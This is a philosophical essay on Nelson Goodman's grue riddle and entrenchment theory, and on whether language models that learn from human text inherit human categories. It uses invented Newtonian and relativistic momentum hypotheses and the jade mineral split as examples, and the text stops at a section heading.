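# Does Learning Human Categories Make AI Conservative? Goodman's Entrenchment, Bad Kinds and Language Models

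## Grue, entrenchment and what a language model learns from text

Entrenchment is a measure of how often people have made predictions about a class of things. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) made it the centre of his theory of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He had noticed that many words fit past observations equally well yet lead to opposite predictions. People rely on some of these words and ignore the others. Goodman proposed that a word is fit for prediction when people have often predicted with it, or with another word for the same things. Critics replied that this rule favours old words over better new ones.

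The dispute now also applies to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from text, much of which records what people observed and what they expected to observe next. If people have bad habits of prediction, a model trained on this text might acquire them too.

### The riddle

In philosophy, a predicate is a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others, such as "green" or "conducts electricity". Some predicates support prediction in a given setting and others do not, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) show. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are third sons. The two generalisations have the same grammatical form, so grammar cannot explain why only the first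 gains support from its instances.

Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented predicate, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examines today is grue, and will still be both green and grue in 2060. An emerald that stays underground, unexamined, until 2050 is grue only if it is blue.

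A gemmologist might keep a notebook listing every emerald that anyone has examined, all of them green. Each was examined before 2050, so each is also grue. Every entry that reads "this emerald is green" could instead read "this emerald is grue" and be true in exactly the same circumstances. The notebook therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, with the same number of favourable cases and no unfavourable ones. But the first emerald to come out of the ground after the start of 2050 will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is. Other dates and colours yield as many rival predicates as anyone cares to invent, so without some restriction on predicates the same notebook would support almost any prediction.

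Most people's first reply is that "grue" is an artificial word. It has a date in its definition and it joins two colours with an "or". Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, defended a version of this reply, on which predicates fit for induction are purely qualitative and their definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman answered it with a companion predicate, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. The four predicates then fit together like this:

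| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before 2050 | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before 2050 | bleen | grue |

An English speaker starts with "green" and "blue" and needs the date to define "grue". Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green" in the same way. For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Whether a predicate's definition includes a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date doesn't show that "grue" is defective in itself.

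An appeal to simplicity fails for the same reason. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that in the grue speaker's language "all emeralds are grue" is the short hypothesis, while "all emeralds are green" becomes "all emeralds are grue before the date and bleen afterwards". Rebuilding the vocabulary from physics upwards might not make ordinary words the simple ones. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on the structure of meaning that AI models learn, raises the possibility that many everyday words would need grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental to reality.

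Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed another test in 1960. They argued that a painter needs only one pot of paint to picture green but two to picture grue. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, reconstructs Goodman's response. A painter could use black and white cross-hatching to stand for grue, and then one picture would be enough. To rule that out, Barker and Achinstein would have to insist on the customary ways of picturing things. Dorst reads this as Goodman's main argument for his own solution: each proposed test separates "green" from "grue" only if people understand the test in the traditional way, so one might as well appeal to tradition directly.

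### Entrenchment and the override rule

Goodman's rule applies to hypotheses of the form "all such-and-suches are so-and-so". He calls a hypothesis supported if some examined case fits it, violated if some examined case contradicts it, and exhausted if the evidence already settles every case it covers. Suppose a census taker asks every man in a room about his brothers and learns that each is a third son. The hypothesis "All the men in this room are third sons" is then exhausted. It is true, but it only records what the census taker found, because there is no one left to make a prediction about.

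We project a hypothesis when we adopt it after all the examined cases have been favourable but while some cases remain unexamined. A predicate's entrenchment is its record of use in such projections. Suppose two conflicting hypotheses are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Each has two predicates, one for the subject and one for what is said of the subject. One hypothesis overrides the other if one of its predicates is much better entrenched than its counterpart and its other predicate is at least as well entrenched as its counterpart.

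"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both pass the preliminary tests, since each has many favourable cases, no contrary ones, and emeralds still to find. They conflict over emeralds not examined before 2050. Both have "emerald" as their subject, so the comparison is between "green" and "grue". People have long projected "green", for example when judging fruit by its colour, but have hardly ever projected "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

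Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. The grue hypothesis is unprojectible because it is overridden. Goodman uses a separate term, "nonprojectible", for ties. For example, the made-up predicate "gred" applies to green things examined before 2050 and to red things otherwise. If nobody had ever thought of "green", the grue and gred hypotheses about emeralds would conflict and neither would have the better record, so Goodman would count both as nonprojectible. Choosing between them would then require more evidence.

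Goodman wrote, in a passage that Dorst quotes, that "not the word itself but the class it selects is what becomes entrenched". Projections with the French "vert" therefore count towards the entrenchment of "green", provided the two words apply to exactly the same things. A new word for exactly the green things would have the same record of past projections as "green" from the start, and an old word that came to apply to a different class would lose its earlier record.

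A predicate's entrenchment depends on how often people have used it to make predictions, not on how often the word appears. By 1994 one annotated bibliography of work on the riddle had more than 300 entries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The word "grue" must appear many thousands of times in that literature, yet it is still barely entrenched, because the philosophers who write it do not expect blue emeralds. Goodman admitted that the line between projecting a predicate and merely using it is inexact. Dorst points out that Goodman more or less dropped the distinction in his reply to Barker and Achinstein, where he treated entrenchment as tradition of use in general. This matters little for the emeralds, but it matters more for a learner whose only evidence is text, because a program can count words more easily than it can tell which sentences record a prediction.

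Goodman wanted only an accurate rule for which inductions people accept as valid. He thought that rules and accepted practice justify each other by being brought into agreement, and that there is no deeper justification. Dorst notes that most philosophers also want to know why the accepted inductions deserve acceptance. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects Goodman's riddle to machine learning, raises the worry that the entrenchment of "green" might be a historical accident. Goodman's theory does not rule this out. Goodman had answers to the charge that his rule is merely conservative, and W. V. Quine argued that evolution had fitted human perception to useful similarities, which science then improves on. But the rule by itself only describes a practice, so if the practice contains mistaken groupings with long records of use, the rule will favour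 those as well.

### What pretraining takes from text

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, sets these weights. Developers assemble a very large collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of this text and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this across the collection.

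The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that language models form internal representations of patterns in their data, such as associations between words, and use them to handle new material. Although nobody writes a rule about emeralds into the network, a network predicting the words after "the ring held a deep green" will do better if its weights somehow encode that emeralds are green and that rings hold gemstones.

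Language models use induction in a fairly literal sense. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes a trained model as a vast collection of probabilistic laws that relate a sequence of tokens to the next token. It argues that models rely on induction twice, when training derives these laws from examples and when the model applies them to a new sequence. But the laws are about text. A model that completes "all emeralds are" with "green" has predicted how a sentence continues, and this doesn't show whether it would also predict the colour of a stone that no one has written about. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues that to understand these systems, we have to keep in mind that they were trained to predict the next word in internet text.

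Pretraining is also only the first stage of training, and its data no longer comes only from people. Anthropic (2026) states that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on public internet text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, and then used substantial post-training to shape it into an assistant. Some of what a current model learns about human categories therefore comes from the output of earlier models, and later training may strengthen or weaken what it learned in pretraining.

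The phrase "inheriting human categories" has several possible meanings, which gemstones can help distinguish. Jewellers traditionally class emerald with ruby and sapphire as precious stones, but mineralogists class it with aquamarine because both are varieties of the mineral beryl. Ruby and sapphire are varieties of corundum.

A model may inherit the vocabulary. It can then use "precious stone" and "beryl" correctly, define both, and say which stones fall under each. This is the weakest form of inheritance, because a model can also define "grue", as a philosopher can, without ever predicting that an emerald will be blue.

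A language model may also learn from text which things writers treat as alike. Its internal representation of emerald might lie close to that of ruby or to that of aquamarine, depending on how writers have described them. A network trained mostly on jewellery catalogues could arrange these representations differently from one trained mostly on mineralogy, even if all the same words appeared in both sets of texts.

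Or the model may inherit the habit of predicting from some groupings and not from others. Suppose a user tells the model that emeralds have been found to crack at a certain temperature, and asks which other stones are likely to do the same. A model that answers "rubies" has projected the property along the jewellers' grouping, and one that answers "aquamarines" has used the mineralogists'. This form of inheritance corresponds to Goodman's entrenchment, and it doesn't always accompany the other two. A model could explain correctly what beryl is and still expect rubies to crack. In what follows, an inherited category is a human grouping that a model has learned from text and uses when it generalises, so a correct definition alone is weak evidence of one.

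Text is only indirect evidence of the projections people have made, because people write down a small part of what they expect and tend to leave out the obvious. Researchers call the resulting distortion reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that, in large text collections, writers mention a colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. If emeralds follow the pattern, the more firmly people expect them to be green, the less often they will mention the colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some of this bias from language alone. Scale does not seem to remove the bias everywhere, however. People who caption images also leave out certain kinds of information,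 and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that models trained on such captions reason poorly about those kinds.

Grammar also obscures projections, because a bare generalisation about bears does not show how far the claim reaches, as "all bears" or "some bears" would. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), a study of how these forms constrain the inferences models draw about categories, says that no known language has a special marker for such generalisations. Dorst's thesis raises a more radical difficulty. Entrenchment belongs to classes, but a text contains only words, and everything people have so far examined and correctly called "green" is also grue. The written record fits both classes, so something else, in the reader or in the learning procedure, has to favour one of them.

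A model can still learn human predictive habits despite all this, just as a child can. But researchers can't tell from the training data alone which groupings a model will project, so they have to test the model itself. The next question is whether a model trained this way also adopts the groupings that people got wrong and, if it does, whether that makes it worse at science, and whether it makes it safer or more dangerous.

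## The charge that entrenchment favours old predicates, and Goodman's answer

Critics make two distinct complaints about Goodman's rule. The conservatism objection is that the rule disfavours new predicates. A predicate introduced last week has no record of projection, so any hypothesis that uses it will be overridden by a conflicting hypothesis in older terms if the evidence fits both. The luck objection concerns the old predicates. If "green" is fit for prediction only because people have predicted with it, it seems to be luck that they began with "green" rather than something like "grue".

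Goodman himself raised the danger to new predicates in the fourth chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the book that sets out his theory. He warned that a rule excluding all unfamiliar predicates would stunt the language. The objection that entrenchment is a matter of luck came mostly from others. Dorst reports that philosophers often think entrenchment too accidental to support an inductive logic, but have rarely argued this rigorously. Olson argues it at length in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*.

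Other critics asked whether the theory works at all. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), Howard Kahane complained that philosophers had written very little about Goodman's own solution. He offered two kinds of counterexample, one against the theory as a whole and one against particular essential parts. Andrzej Zabludowski attacked the theory in a series of papers between 1974 and 1982, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian answered him. In *A Query on Entrenchment*, Creath (1978) credited Goodman's side with ingenious defences but pointed to a little-discussed obstacle to applying the theory. A version of the rule that met every technical counterexample might still favour old predicates, so the conservatism objection must be argued separately.

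### Momentum before fast particles

The following example is invented, but its physics is real. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, or mv. In Einstein's special relativity, it is γmv, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. The factor γ is almost exactly 1 at ordinary speeds and grows without limit as v approaches c.

| Speed | γ | How far γmv exceeds mv |
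|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s, about the Earth's speed round the sun | 1.000000005 | 5 parts in a billion |
| One tenth of the speed of light | 1.005 | half a per cent |
| Nine tenths of the speed of light | 2.29 | 129 per cent |

Suppose physicists have never measured anything faster than 30 km/s, and their instruments are accurate to one part in a million. Their Newtonian hypothesis is that every moving body has a momentum within a millionth of mv, and their relativistic hypothesis is that every moving body has a momentum within a millionth of γmv. The margins are needed because a moving body has only one momentum, which cannot exactly equal both mv and γmv. Every body they have measured satisfies both hypotheses, just as every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Above about 600 km/s the margins no longer overlap, so no body can satisfy both.

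Under the rule, the Newtonian hypothesis overrides the relativistic one, which is therefore unprojectible. Both hypotheses have many favourable cases, no contrary ones and plenty of bodies still to measure, and they share the subject "moving body". But people have projected "mv" for two centuries, to planets, cannonballs and gas molecules, and nobody has ever projected "γmv". A French word can share the record of an English word that picks out the same class, but "γmv" can't share the record of "mv" in this way. The two predicates pick out different classes, since particles faster than 600 km/s exist whether or not anyone has measured them. A physicist who followed the rule would predict less than half the true momentum of a particle at nine tenths of the speed of light.

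In reality, physicists had awkward data before Einstein's 1905 paper, because Walter Kaufmann began publishing measurements of fast electrons in 1901. The constructed case is closer to the position of a reader, or a language model, with only text from before 1900.

A single good measurement at nine tenths of the speed of light violates the Newtonian hypothesis and eliminates it. The relativistic hypothesis is still not projectible, because any number of other formulas agree with γmv at every speed measured so far and differ from it elsewhere, and those formulas have no record either. As long as none is better entrenched than the rest, Goodman's rule makes them all nonprojectible, and physicists need further measurements or some other reason to choose one. They did face a similar choice between Einstein's formula for the electron and a rival that Max Abraham had proposed, and Kaufmann's results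 of 1906 seemed at first to favour Abraham's.

### What the rule lets in

Goodman first replies that his rule removes hypotheses, not predicates, and does so only after a hypothesis has been compared with a particular rival that conflicts with it. "Conducts electricity" and "is radioactive" were once new, and he insisted that a theory of induction has to allow new predicates like these.

"Is radioactive" shows how a new predicate can come into use. Before Henri Becquerel's discovery in 1896, nobody sorted materials by whether they gave off this kind of radiation. When Marie Curie found in 1898 that thorium gives it off as uranium does, the hypothesis that all thorium is radioactive didn't conflict with any older hypothesis, because there was none about thorium's radiation. Each later prediction that used the predicate added to its record. I think most new scientific vocabulary probably enters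 this way, by describing things about which people had made no predictions.

The reply is less effective for momentum, where the new hypothesis conflicts with an old one about the same bodies. Physicists in the constructed case may define "γmv", calculate with it and design an experiment around it. The rule only stops them from adopting the relativistic hypothesis while the Newtonian one still stands. They could also project "γmv" within a range where nobody disagrees. "All bodies slower than 30 km/s have a momentum within a millionth of γmv" is consistent with Newtonian mechanics, and each projection of it would make "γmv" more entrenched. But "grue" could become entrenched in the same way. "All emeralds examined before 2050 are grue" does not conflict with the green hypothesis either, and someone could project it every day until 2050.

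### Parent predicates and overhypotheses

Even a new predicate with no old rival has rivals as new as itself. In 1898 "is radioactive" had hardly any record of use, and neither did "is radioactive if someone examines it before 2050, and is otherwise inert". Goodman chose between such predicates by comparing their parents. A parent of a predicate is a second predicate that applies to the class of things the first picks out. "Uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things, for example, so it is a parent of "red". A predicate can inherit entrenchment from a parent as well as earn it through its own use. The class of radioactive things behaves uniformly near a photographic plate, which the radiation fogs. The class the rival picks out does not, so only "is radioactive" inherits entrenchment from the familiar idea of things that behave alike.

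His other device is the overhypothesis, a more general hypothesis whose predicates are parents of the predicates in the one at issue. In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each holds marbles of a single colour, although the colour varies from bag to bag. She then draws one red marble from a new bag in the same stack. One marble is weak evidence that all the marbles in the bag are red. But the emptied bags support the overhypothesis that every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour, which in turn supports the hypothesis about the new bag. An overhypothesis must itself be projectible. Otherwise, one about bags uniform in grue or bleen would lend just as much support to predictions about grue marbles.

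"γmv" gains no advantage over "mv" from parent predicates. Its most plausible parent is something like "alike in following one formula for momentum in terms of mass and velocity", and the bodies that satisfy "mv" are alike in that way too. Both predicates inherit equal entrenchment, so "mv" remains better entrenched because of its two centuries of use.

An overhypothesis looks more promising, because physicists did have one. The laws of electricity and magnetism keep the same form for all observers in steady motion relative to one another, provided that the observers' measurements of space and time are related by equations called the Lorentz transformations. Newton's mechanics keeps its form under an older set of equations. Physicists cannot tell from measurements on slow bodies which set mechanics follows. But a physicist may expect every branch of physics to share one set, as the marbles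 in a bag share one colour. Electromagnetism is then like a marble already drawn, and she will expect mechanics to follow the Lorentz transformations too. If momentum is also to be conserved in collisions, this leads to γmv. Einstein argued from a demand of this kind in 1905, and Max Planck derived the relativistic formula for momentum the following year.

So Goodman's theory can account for one way in which a new predicate gains support without direct evidence. But overhypotheses raise or lower the projectibility of hypotheses that have survived the conflicts, and by then the Newtonian hypothesis has already overridden the relativistic one. A defender could answer that the Newtonian hypothesis also conflicts with the combination of two well-supported claims, the laws of electromagnetism and the old principle that physics is the same for all steadily moving observers. If nothing overrides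 that combination, the Newtonian hypothesis is no longer projectible. But that would produce a stand-off, and physicists still would not be entitled to project γmv.

### Delay, or a false description of science

As advice, the rule is less foolish than the momentum case makes it look. Without an argument from electromagnetism, measurements of slow bodies support γmv no more than they support endless other formulas that approach mv at low speeds, nearly all of which are false. It is reasonable to keep the old formula until something goes wrong with it, especially as the rule leaves everyone free to look for cases where it fails. Following the rule does delay the switch to a better formula, and some predictions will be false in the meantime. The delay could be long if the decisive cases are hard to reach, or if the old predicate gives nobody a reason to look for them.

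But Goodman meant to describe accepted practice more than to give advice, so it counts against him if scientists have reasonably adopted a new theory before the old one failed. Johannes Kepler is a possible example. In 1596 he defended Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy in print, more than a decade before the telescope produced evidence for it. At the time, tables based on Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions about as well as tables based on Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. Kepler was impressed that the newer system explained things that the older one had to assume separately, such as why Mars appears to move backwards only when it is opposite the sun. He did not appeal to how often anyone had used a predicate to make predictions.

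The example is imperfect because both sets of tables were sometimes wrong by a degree or more. On Goodman's definitions, these contrary cases violated both systems, so neither was a candidate for projection. This is also awkward for the rule, because scientists often keep a theory despite known misfits, while the rule discards any hypothesis with a contrary case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the historian and philosopher of science held that science has periods of stable growth, punctuated by revolutions that revise what went before. In the stable periods, scientists learn their trade from past achievements and use them as models for new work, so most science is conservative by design. Goodman's rule fits these periods fairly well. Wilson (1983), in *Kuhn and Goodman*, compared the two philosophers under the subtitle "Revolutionary vs. conservative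 science".

Revolutions fit the rule badly because new predicates then defeat old ones. A second reason is Kuhn's argument that theories from different periods are incommensurable, meaning that comparisons between them fail in certain deep ways. He thought, for example, that "mass" did not mean the same in Newton's physics as in Einstein's. The constructed case assumed that the "m" in "mv" and the "m" in "γmv" stand for one quantity. If they don't, the two hypotheses may not conflict in the way Goodman's comparison requires, and then entrenchment cannot decide between them.

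Hilary Putnam, in his foreword to the fourth edition of Goodman's book (1983), pointed out that the theory's ordering of hypotheses is not fixed in advance but changes with the history of science. The rule therefore does not tie anyone to the vocabulary of a particular century. Momentum is an example. Physicists who work with particle accelerators have projected "γmv" for decades, so a rival introduced today would be the one with no record of past projection.

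Still, a predicate's record grows only after people begin to project it, so a changing record cannot explain why they began. The record also never shrinks. Fast particles violated the Newtonian hypothesis, but they did not remove any past projections of "mv" from its record. Goodman did not regard categories as permanent. Dorst traces this attitude to C. I. Lewis, who wrote that we replace failed concepts with corrected ones that take account of the failure. Yet the rule has a step for dropping a failed hypothesis but no step for abandoning a failed predicate.

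### Whether the right predicates won by luck

Olson presses the luck objection with an imaginary visitor, Mr Grue, whose culture differs from ours only in its long practice of projecting "grue". Mr Grue predicts that the emeralds people first examine after the chosen date will be blue. Goodman has to accept that this prediction is as well justified for Mr Grue as the prediction that they will be green is for us, although both rest on the same observations of the same emeralds. Olson concludes that if different habits would have justified the opposite prediction equally well, habit justifies neither prediction. A better history of success cannot favour "green", because until the date "grue" would have succeeded every time that "green" did. He adds that a child who has not yet learned a language knows nothing about the past record of any predicate, so entrenchment cannot explain how the child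 works out which things "green" groups together.

Goodman rejected Quine's appeal to evolution, which might seem to remove the element of luck. As Dorst recounts, he replied that creatures that sorted things by "grue" would have done exactly as well up to now, so natural selection could not have favoured sorting by "green". An inborn tendency to notice green things would also need some feature of the class to respond to, and that feature would then be the real test of projectibility. Goodman was content to say that our predicates came from "chance choices sanctified by habit".

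Another way to look for a reason is to consider versions of "grue" whose dates have passed, but this argument is circular. If people in 1940 had projected a version that switched from green to blue in 1950, they would have been wrong about every emerald examined since. This is a real difference between our practice and many we might have had. But to conclude that the 2050 version will fail too, we have to project from past dates to a future one, and we were looking for a reason to choose one such projection over another.

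Olson's own solution is that people can see that green things are alike without first having a concept of green, whereas grue things need not be alike. Goodman distrusted appeals to similarity. He described three glasses, two of clear liquid and one of red. The two clear ones look most alike. But if one of them holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red one holds water with harmless colouring, a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water together. Olson can answer that the clear glasses still look alike to the thirsty person, and for colours this seems right. But he concentrates on properties that people perceive directly. Nobody sees that bodies with momentum γmv are alike, so his solution would have been of little use to the physicists.

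Dorst thinks entrenchment deserves more serious attention than it usually gets, and he does not press the conservatism objection. He argues that Goodman's reasoning makes it impossible to find out which predicates are entrenched, from either speech or written text. Pointing at samples does not settle what a speaker means, a verbal explanation uses further words that raise the same doubt, and Goodman had ruled out appealing to shared inborn concepts. Dorst compares this to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. A person who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", an operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The person's earlier sums fit both meanings, because they all used numbers below 57.

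If Dorst is right, the fact that physicists wrote "mv" for two centuries does not show what they projected to fast bodies, unless it is already clear how they would have gone on using the multiplication sign. He leaves open whether to accept the premises behind this result. Anyone who rejects them and thinks people know what their words apply to still has to deal with the objections about novelty and luck.

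Goodman's direct answer to the luck objection was that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". On this view, people could not have been lucky to pick the right predicates, because no standard of rightness existed apart from their practice. Similarly, it was no coincidence that the metal bar once used to define the metre was a metre long.

Goodman's answer implies, oddly, that "mv" was the right predicate for momentum in 1890. He could accept this and add that a projectible hypothesis may turn out to be false, as the Newtonian one did. But physicists also think they learned that "mv" had never been the right way to group fast bodies, however many people had predicted with it. By Goodman's standard, they can say only that "γmv" has since built up its own record of use. He applied the same standard to kinds, and held that two things are more akin when a more specific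 and better entrenched predicate applies to both. Two stones would then be akin partly because people had long called them both jade, and a mineralogist who says they never belonged together needs some standard other than past use.

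## Jade and pre-Darwinian animal groups: long-used kinds that science gave up

People in China have prized jade for nearly eight thousand years, which has given the predicate "jade" more time than almost any other to build up a record of projection. In 1863 a French chemist showed that the name covered two different minerals. Zoologists have likewise broken up animal groupings that earlier naturalists relied on, and some of those groupings were very old. If entrenchment is what makes a predicate fit for prediction, these cases need explaining, because scientists replaced predicates that had long records with others that had hardly any.

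### Two stones under one name

According to *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context* (Barnes, 2018), the Chinese word *yu*, usually translated as "jade", traditionally meant beautiful stones worth making into ritual objects and ornaments. It was never a strict mineral name. In his ancient dictionary, the *Shuo Wen*, Xu Shen credited jade with five virtues and tied them to its lustre, sound, hardness, smoothness and translucence, all of which a carver can judge without a laboratory.

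In China, the most prized of these stones was nephrite, a rock of matted fibres that people gathered from rivers in what is now Xinjiang. But *yu* also included many other stones. Barnes writes that Wen Guang and Jing Zhichun analysed 268 Neolithic pieces listed as jade in excavation reports. They identified 204 as nephrite, and the other 64 were of 21 other kinds of rock and mineral.

Jadeite reached China much later. A little came from Burma after its discovery there in the 13th century, but merchants imported it commercially only after 1784. Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012), in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, report that the Chinese understood the Burmese stone was different and named its vivid green variety *feicui*, after kingfisher feathers.

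The European word first referred to the other mineral, jadeite. Spaniards in 16th-century Mesoamerica found people using it against pains in the side and called it "stone of the loin", which became "jade" in French and English. The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* explains that the American supply then dried up, and that Europeans forgot the material but kept the word, which they applied to carvings arriving from China.

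Alexis Damour, the French chemist, analysed nephrite in 1846 and found that it was an amphibole, a member of a large family of silicate minerals. In 1860 British and French troops sacked the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many of its jades reached Europe. Damour found that the intensely green stones were chemically different from nephrite, and in 1863 he named their mineral jadeite. Barnes compares the two:

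| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂ | NaAlSi₂O₆ |
| Texture of the rock | matted fibres | usually interlocking blocky or fan-shaped crystals |
| Density (g/cm³) | 2.9–3.01 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6–6.5 | 6–7 |

Gemmologists have continued to subdivide jade. In a 2014 study in the journal of the gemmological association Gem-A, Leander Franz and colleagues compared jades from Myanmar that consist of three different minerals, jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor, and suggested practical names for them. Even "jadeite", the name Damour introduced, may not be permanent, since the last chapter of Hughes (2025), a history of jade's names in *Broken Bangle*, is titled "From Jadeite To Fei Cui".

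### Kim's argument that jade samples can fail to support a claim about jade

Many philosophers think that creatures with very different bodies could all feel pain. In his 1992 paper *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim doubted that such a mixed class could appear in scientific laws, and he compared it to jade.

Kim imagines that people have observed millions of samples that fit the generalisation "jade is green". Someone then rereads the records and finds that every sample was jadeite. He says we should stop regarding the generalisation as well confirmed, because the samples strongly support "jadeite is green" but have no bearing on nephrite. Yet every sample was a piece of green jade, so each is a favourable case of the original claim.

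Kim also shows what would go wrong if we projected freely from such classes. A green emerald is a green thing that is "either an emerald or a ruby". If green emeralds confirmed that everything in this class is green, they would also confirm its consequence that rubies are green, even if no one had looked at a ruby.

An obvious objection is that any class can be divided. Emeralds are either African or not, yet people still project "green" from African emeralds to Colombian ones. Kim replies that emeralds from different continents are alike in the way we expect members of one kind to be, while jadeite and nephrite are not. He connects this to a background belief that a mineral's microscopic structure determines and explains many of its other properties.

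Goodman's rule seems to permit the step from jadeite to nephrite that Kim rejects. In Kim's story, "all jade is green" has many favourable cases, no contrary ones and plenty of stones still to examine. The rival hypothesis that all jade is green if it is jadeite and white if it is nephrite fits the same samples. But people have constantly projected "green" and have never projected the compound predicate, so the green hypothesis overrides its rival. "All nephrite is white" can't compete either, because nobody in the story has examined any nephrite, so it has no support. The rule would block the green hypothesis only if some better entrenched rival turned up.

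Much jade is not green, so nobody who handled real jade could have compiled Kim's records. The finest nephrite from Xinjiang is a milky white that the trade calls "mutton fat", and Barnes notes that in 2010 it sold for US$3,000 an ounce, more than gold. Density would make a more realistic example. A Beijing dealer in 1780 who had weighed a thousand pieces of nephrite, but had never seen jadeite from Burma, could have concluded that all jade has a density of about 3 grams per cubic centimetre. Jadeite is at least a tenth denser, so his first piece would have contradicted that conclusion.

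### The size of the mistake

An 18th-century rule by Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of category matters. If *s* of *n* examined cases have a property, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next case will have it. The rule assumes that, before any cases were examined, every possible proportion with the property was equally likely, and that the order of the cases doesn't matter.

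Suppose a collector has seen 1,000 pieces of jadeite, all green, and no nephrite. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1001/1002, or about 0.999, that the next piece of jadeite will be green. If she treats the two minerals separately, she has no evidence about nephrite, and the rule gives 1/2 for the first piece. If she groups them together as jade, the rule gives about 0.999 for that piece too, so she would accept odds of about a thousand to one that it will be green.

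Suppose that the first pieces of nephrite she sees are all white. Her estimates for the next one then change as follows:

| White nephrites seen so far | Next nephrite green, minerals treated separately | Next nephrite green, minerals lumped as jade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1001/1002 = 0.999 |
| 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1001/1003 = 0.998 |
| 10 | 1/12 = 0.08 | 1001/1012 = 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 1/1002 = 0.001 | 1001/2002 = 0.5 |

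After ten white nephrites in a row, the lumped estimate still puts the chance of green at almost 99 per cent. It falls to a half only after a thousand. The collector is learning from her mistakes, but she is correcting the proportion of green jade when she needs to split jade into two categories.

Splitting a category can also make predictions worse. Someone who has seen 1,000 green emeralds from Africa, but treats emeralds from elsewhere as a separate class, gives a probability of only 1/2 that the first Colombian emerald will be green. Laplace's rule takes her categories as given, so she can't use it to decide whether to divide them. She can hedge if she has a view about that. For example, if she thinks the two sorts of jade are equally likely to share one proportion of green stones or to have unrelated proportions, her probability that the first nephrite is green is halfway between 0.999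 and 0.5, or about 0.75. The green jadeites she has seen don't change those even odds, because they are equally probable either way.

### Predictions that jade still supports

Kim concluded that a class with a mixed physical basis is unfit for scientific laws. McClamrock objects in *Emergence Unscathed* that Kim assumes scientists must group things by all their physical powers. Scientists often group things by only some of those powers. Astronomers who study orbits group bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore what the bodies are made of. A programmer can treat a variable in a running program as one thing even though the machine keeps moving it between memory locations and changing its format. Members of such classes share some of their powers without sharing a physical make-up.

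McClamrock accepts that there may be no interesting scientific grouping that contains only jadeite and nephrite, and adds that one such case proves little about psychology. But a class can support predictions even if other classes support them too, and jade does so in the workshop. Both stones are exceptionally tough. AMNH notes that they rarely break under a hammer blow, so carvers can give them fine and intricate forms with little risk. Barnes adds that neither can easily be shaped by chipping, so carvers have to grind them slowly with abrasives.

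A carver who had worked only nephrite and expected the first jadeite boulder from Burma to need the same treatment would have been right. If 1,000 pieces of nephrite have survived a hammer blow, lumping the two stones together gives a probability of 0.999 that the first piece of jadeite will survive too, while splitting them gives 1/2. Here, unlike in the collector's case, lumping gives the much better estimate. Both stones are tough because their crystals interlock, although the crystals differ in chemistry and shape.

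Trade is a less reliable guide. At a jade market in Guangzhou in 2012, Hughes and colleagues bought white pebbles that looked like nephrite from Xinjiang. In their photograph of seven purchases, three are nephrite and four are imitations that laboratories later identified as glass. The glass was noticeably lighter, with a specific gravity of 2.53 compared with 2.95 for the nephrite. A buyer who goes by appearance is using a category that includes the glass, and she needs a mineralogist's tests to exclude it.

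So science has given up jade as a kind for predicting density or chemical composition, but the category is still good for choosing tools. Kim's argument is sound about density and composition, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to have the category.

### Whether anyone discovered that jade was two kinds

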